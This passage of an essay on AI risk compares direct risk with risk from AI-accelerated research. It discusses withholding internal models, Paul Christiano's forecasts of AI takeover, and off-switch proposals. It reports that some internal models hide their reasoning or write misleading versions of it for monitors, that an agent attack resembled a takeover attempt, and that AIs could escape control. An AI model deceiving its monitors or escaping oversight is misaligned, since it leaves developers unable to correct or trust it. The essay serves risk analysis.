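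Greenblatt thinks a weaker version of any such method would come first. Companies would run it on enormous chip clusters, combine it with language models, and automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Language models also rest on a fairly simple idea, which he thinks a 30-page guide could explain, and they still took many years to get this far. Byrnes answers that he measures the time to superintelligence only from when the new AI does things that language models can't, and that by then the new AI will be almost finished.

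Events since 2025 have gone against part of Byrnes's view. He used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that had stayed open despite a million-dollar prize, and a language model has now helped to prove it. He also expected language models to remain ordinary tools for researchers, but Claude now leads some of Anthropic's research. A much better method may still exist, but these events make it more likely that AI will help to find it, in which case human-level AI would be an important cause of the risk after all.

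### Would it help not to release the strongest models?

If the main danger is that AI speeds up AI research, the most dangerous users are the AI companies, which can use a model for research whether or not anyone else has access to it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plans to release a model it called Model 2, which its staff were using heavily for programming, for agents and for producing data.

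Companies often respond to a dangerous ability by limiting access. In August, OpenAI delayed its Astra model and, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), introduced new safety practices because the model might pose critical cybersecurity risks. That month, Anthropic said it wouldn't have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. In September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to release the model broadly but to give only trusted testers its strongest hacking abilities at first.

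Restricting customers' access to a model makes sense for hacking and biological weapons, since most of the danger depends on who is using the model, but it does much less about the risks of AI research. In a securities filing in November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold for accelerated AI research in its own safety policy, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Keeping those models away from customers wouldn't slow that acceleration, so the company would have to restrict what its own staff and agents do with them.

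Mills, drawing on more than two dozen sources, describes a dispute inside Anthropic and OpenAI over what to do about future models. Many employees no longer think the companies can safely release their strongest internal models, which are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard or impossible to control in tests. These models don't yet surpass people in virtually every field. Some employees want to keep future models for internal use and perhaps sell products built with them in science or business, while others think the companies should stop training new models altogether.

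The employees' worries apply at least as much inside the companies as outside. The sources say that some internal models hide their reasoning, or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than us "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". An AI that can trick its developers is particularly dangerous when it is helping them to build the next one. Anthropic's spokesperson likewise said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company had delayed the start of one model's training to improve security. OpenAI said it had new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

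Internal use could even increase development risk. Computers that would have served customers would be free for research, and outsiders would have fewer chances to notice strange behaviour. A few executives would also have exclusive access to the best AI, which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry could help enable a coup. But the company would have less revenue to spend on chips, which might slow its research. The effect on development risk is therefore unclear, while keeping the model internal fairly obviously helps against terrorists and criminals. Withholding a model is a good precaution mainly for people who think direct risk is large.

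### Christiano's forecast

In a lecture in Toronto in November, Paul Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Christiano helped invent the technique that made chatbots follow instructions well, and he now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) also quotes his view that there is "material risk even within the next six to 18 months".

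Christiano meant takeover in a strong sense. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he said an attempt by President Trump to stop the AIs would be as useless as one person trying to stop the US army. Christiano said he had no mathematical model and that any number was a subjective opinion. He thought the odds would be something like a coin toss if companies built AI as fast as they could. He doesn't think they will go that fast, so he expects the real risk to be much lower, but still exceptionally high even if governments respond realistically.

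In September, he had estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three. Those two figures imply that, if the first year went well, the chance over the following two years would be

1 − (0.85 ÷ 0.96) ≈ 11.5%

or about 6% a year. So he expected the danger to grow as AI improved, although not dramatically. He became more worried in the autumn, when AI made more progress in mathematics in a month than, by his reckoning, the previous decade had produced. He raised his estimate of the chance that AI progress will keep accelerating from a half to about two thirds, with low confidence.

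Christiano's forecast is an estimate of T, not D, because it assumes that development continues. Much of his argument concerns what happens after AI automates AI research. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) explain in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that this could soon lead to billions of agents that are better than the best people at almost everything and think much faster, which is the kind of danger the claim predicts.

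His shorter-term forecast is harder to classify. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he gives a real chance that within 6 to 18 months, humanity would find it very hard to prevail against AI systems that wanted to escape its control. He thinks the Hugging Face attack went almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles or try to take over completely. If agents only slightly better than July's could do those things too, premise 1 would be doubtful. But he expects AI research to accelerate during the same months, so even a takeover next year might come from systems well above human level.

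Infobae reports that the website Gizmodo responded sceptically, pointing out that some AI safety organisations raise money and that urgency helps them do so, though it thought it would be cynical to leave the matter there. A more serious reason for caution is that Christiano hasn't published a calculation connecting the evidence he has to a number. He also complained that AI companies hold the most important evidence.

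### What if governments get it wrong?

If governments wrongly believe that human-level AI can't cause a permanent disaster by itself, they might agree to stop training more capable AI and then relax. Companies could run hundreds of millions of copies, armies could replace most of their soldiers with AI, and a president with a loyal enough AI could stay in power for good. Governments would also see little reason to pay for better defences against engineered diseases. Most of these problems would take years to develop, so people might notice and change course, but a plague or a coup could happen before anybody reconsidered.

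Suppose the claim is true and governments ignore it. They might test every released product for its ability to help terrorists or hackers, and prosecute companies whose chatbots harm people. Meanwhile, companies could hand AI research over to models that no regulator had examined. A company might then have a superintelligence before it had any product to test, and people would have very little time to correct the mistake.

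The second mistake looks worse unless direct risk makes up a large share of the total. With the earlier figures of 2% for D and 30% for T, halving direct risk would remove 1 percentage point of risk, while halving the rest would remove 14. If D were 15%, each would remove 7.5 points. So even somebody who thinks half the danger is direct has as much reason to worry about development as about direct risk, if the two measures are equally hard to carry out.

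Some measures would help either way. MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch" for advanced AI by tracking AI chips, confining the most advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agreeing in advance on who can order a shutdown. Bayesian Investor's *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* strongly supports this but opposes MIRI's call for a long halt as expensive and risky. An off switch could stop a dangerous training run or an outbreak of human-level agents like the one in RAND's exercises, where the players lacked this kind of tool.

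Byrnes doubts that tracking chips would achieve much. If a gaming card is enough to train a superintelligence, tens of thousands of groups around the world could do it, and governments couldn't watch them all. The off switch also has a weakness if human-level AI is itself the danger, because a government that used the AI to stay in power permanently would control the switch.
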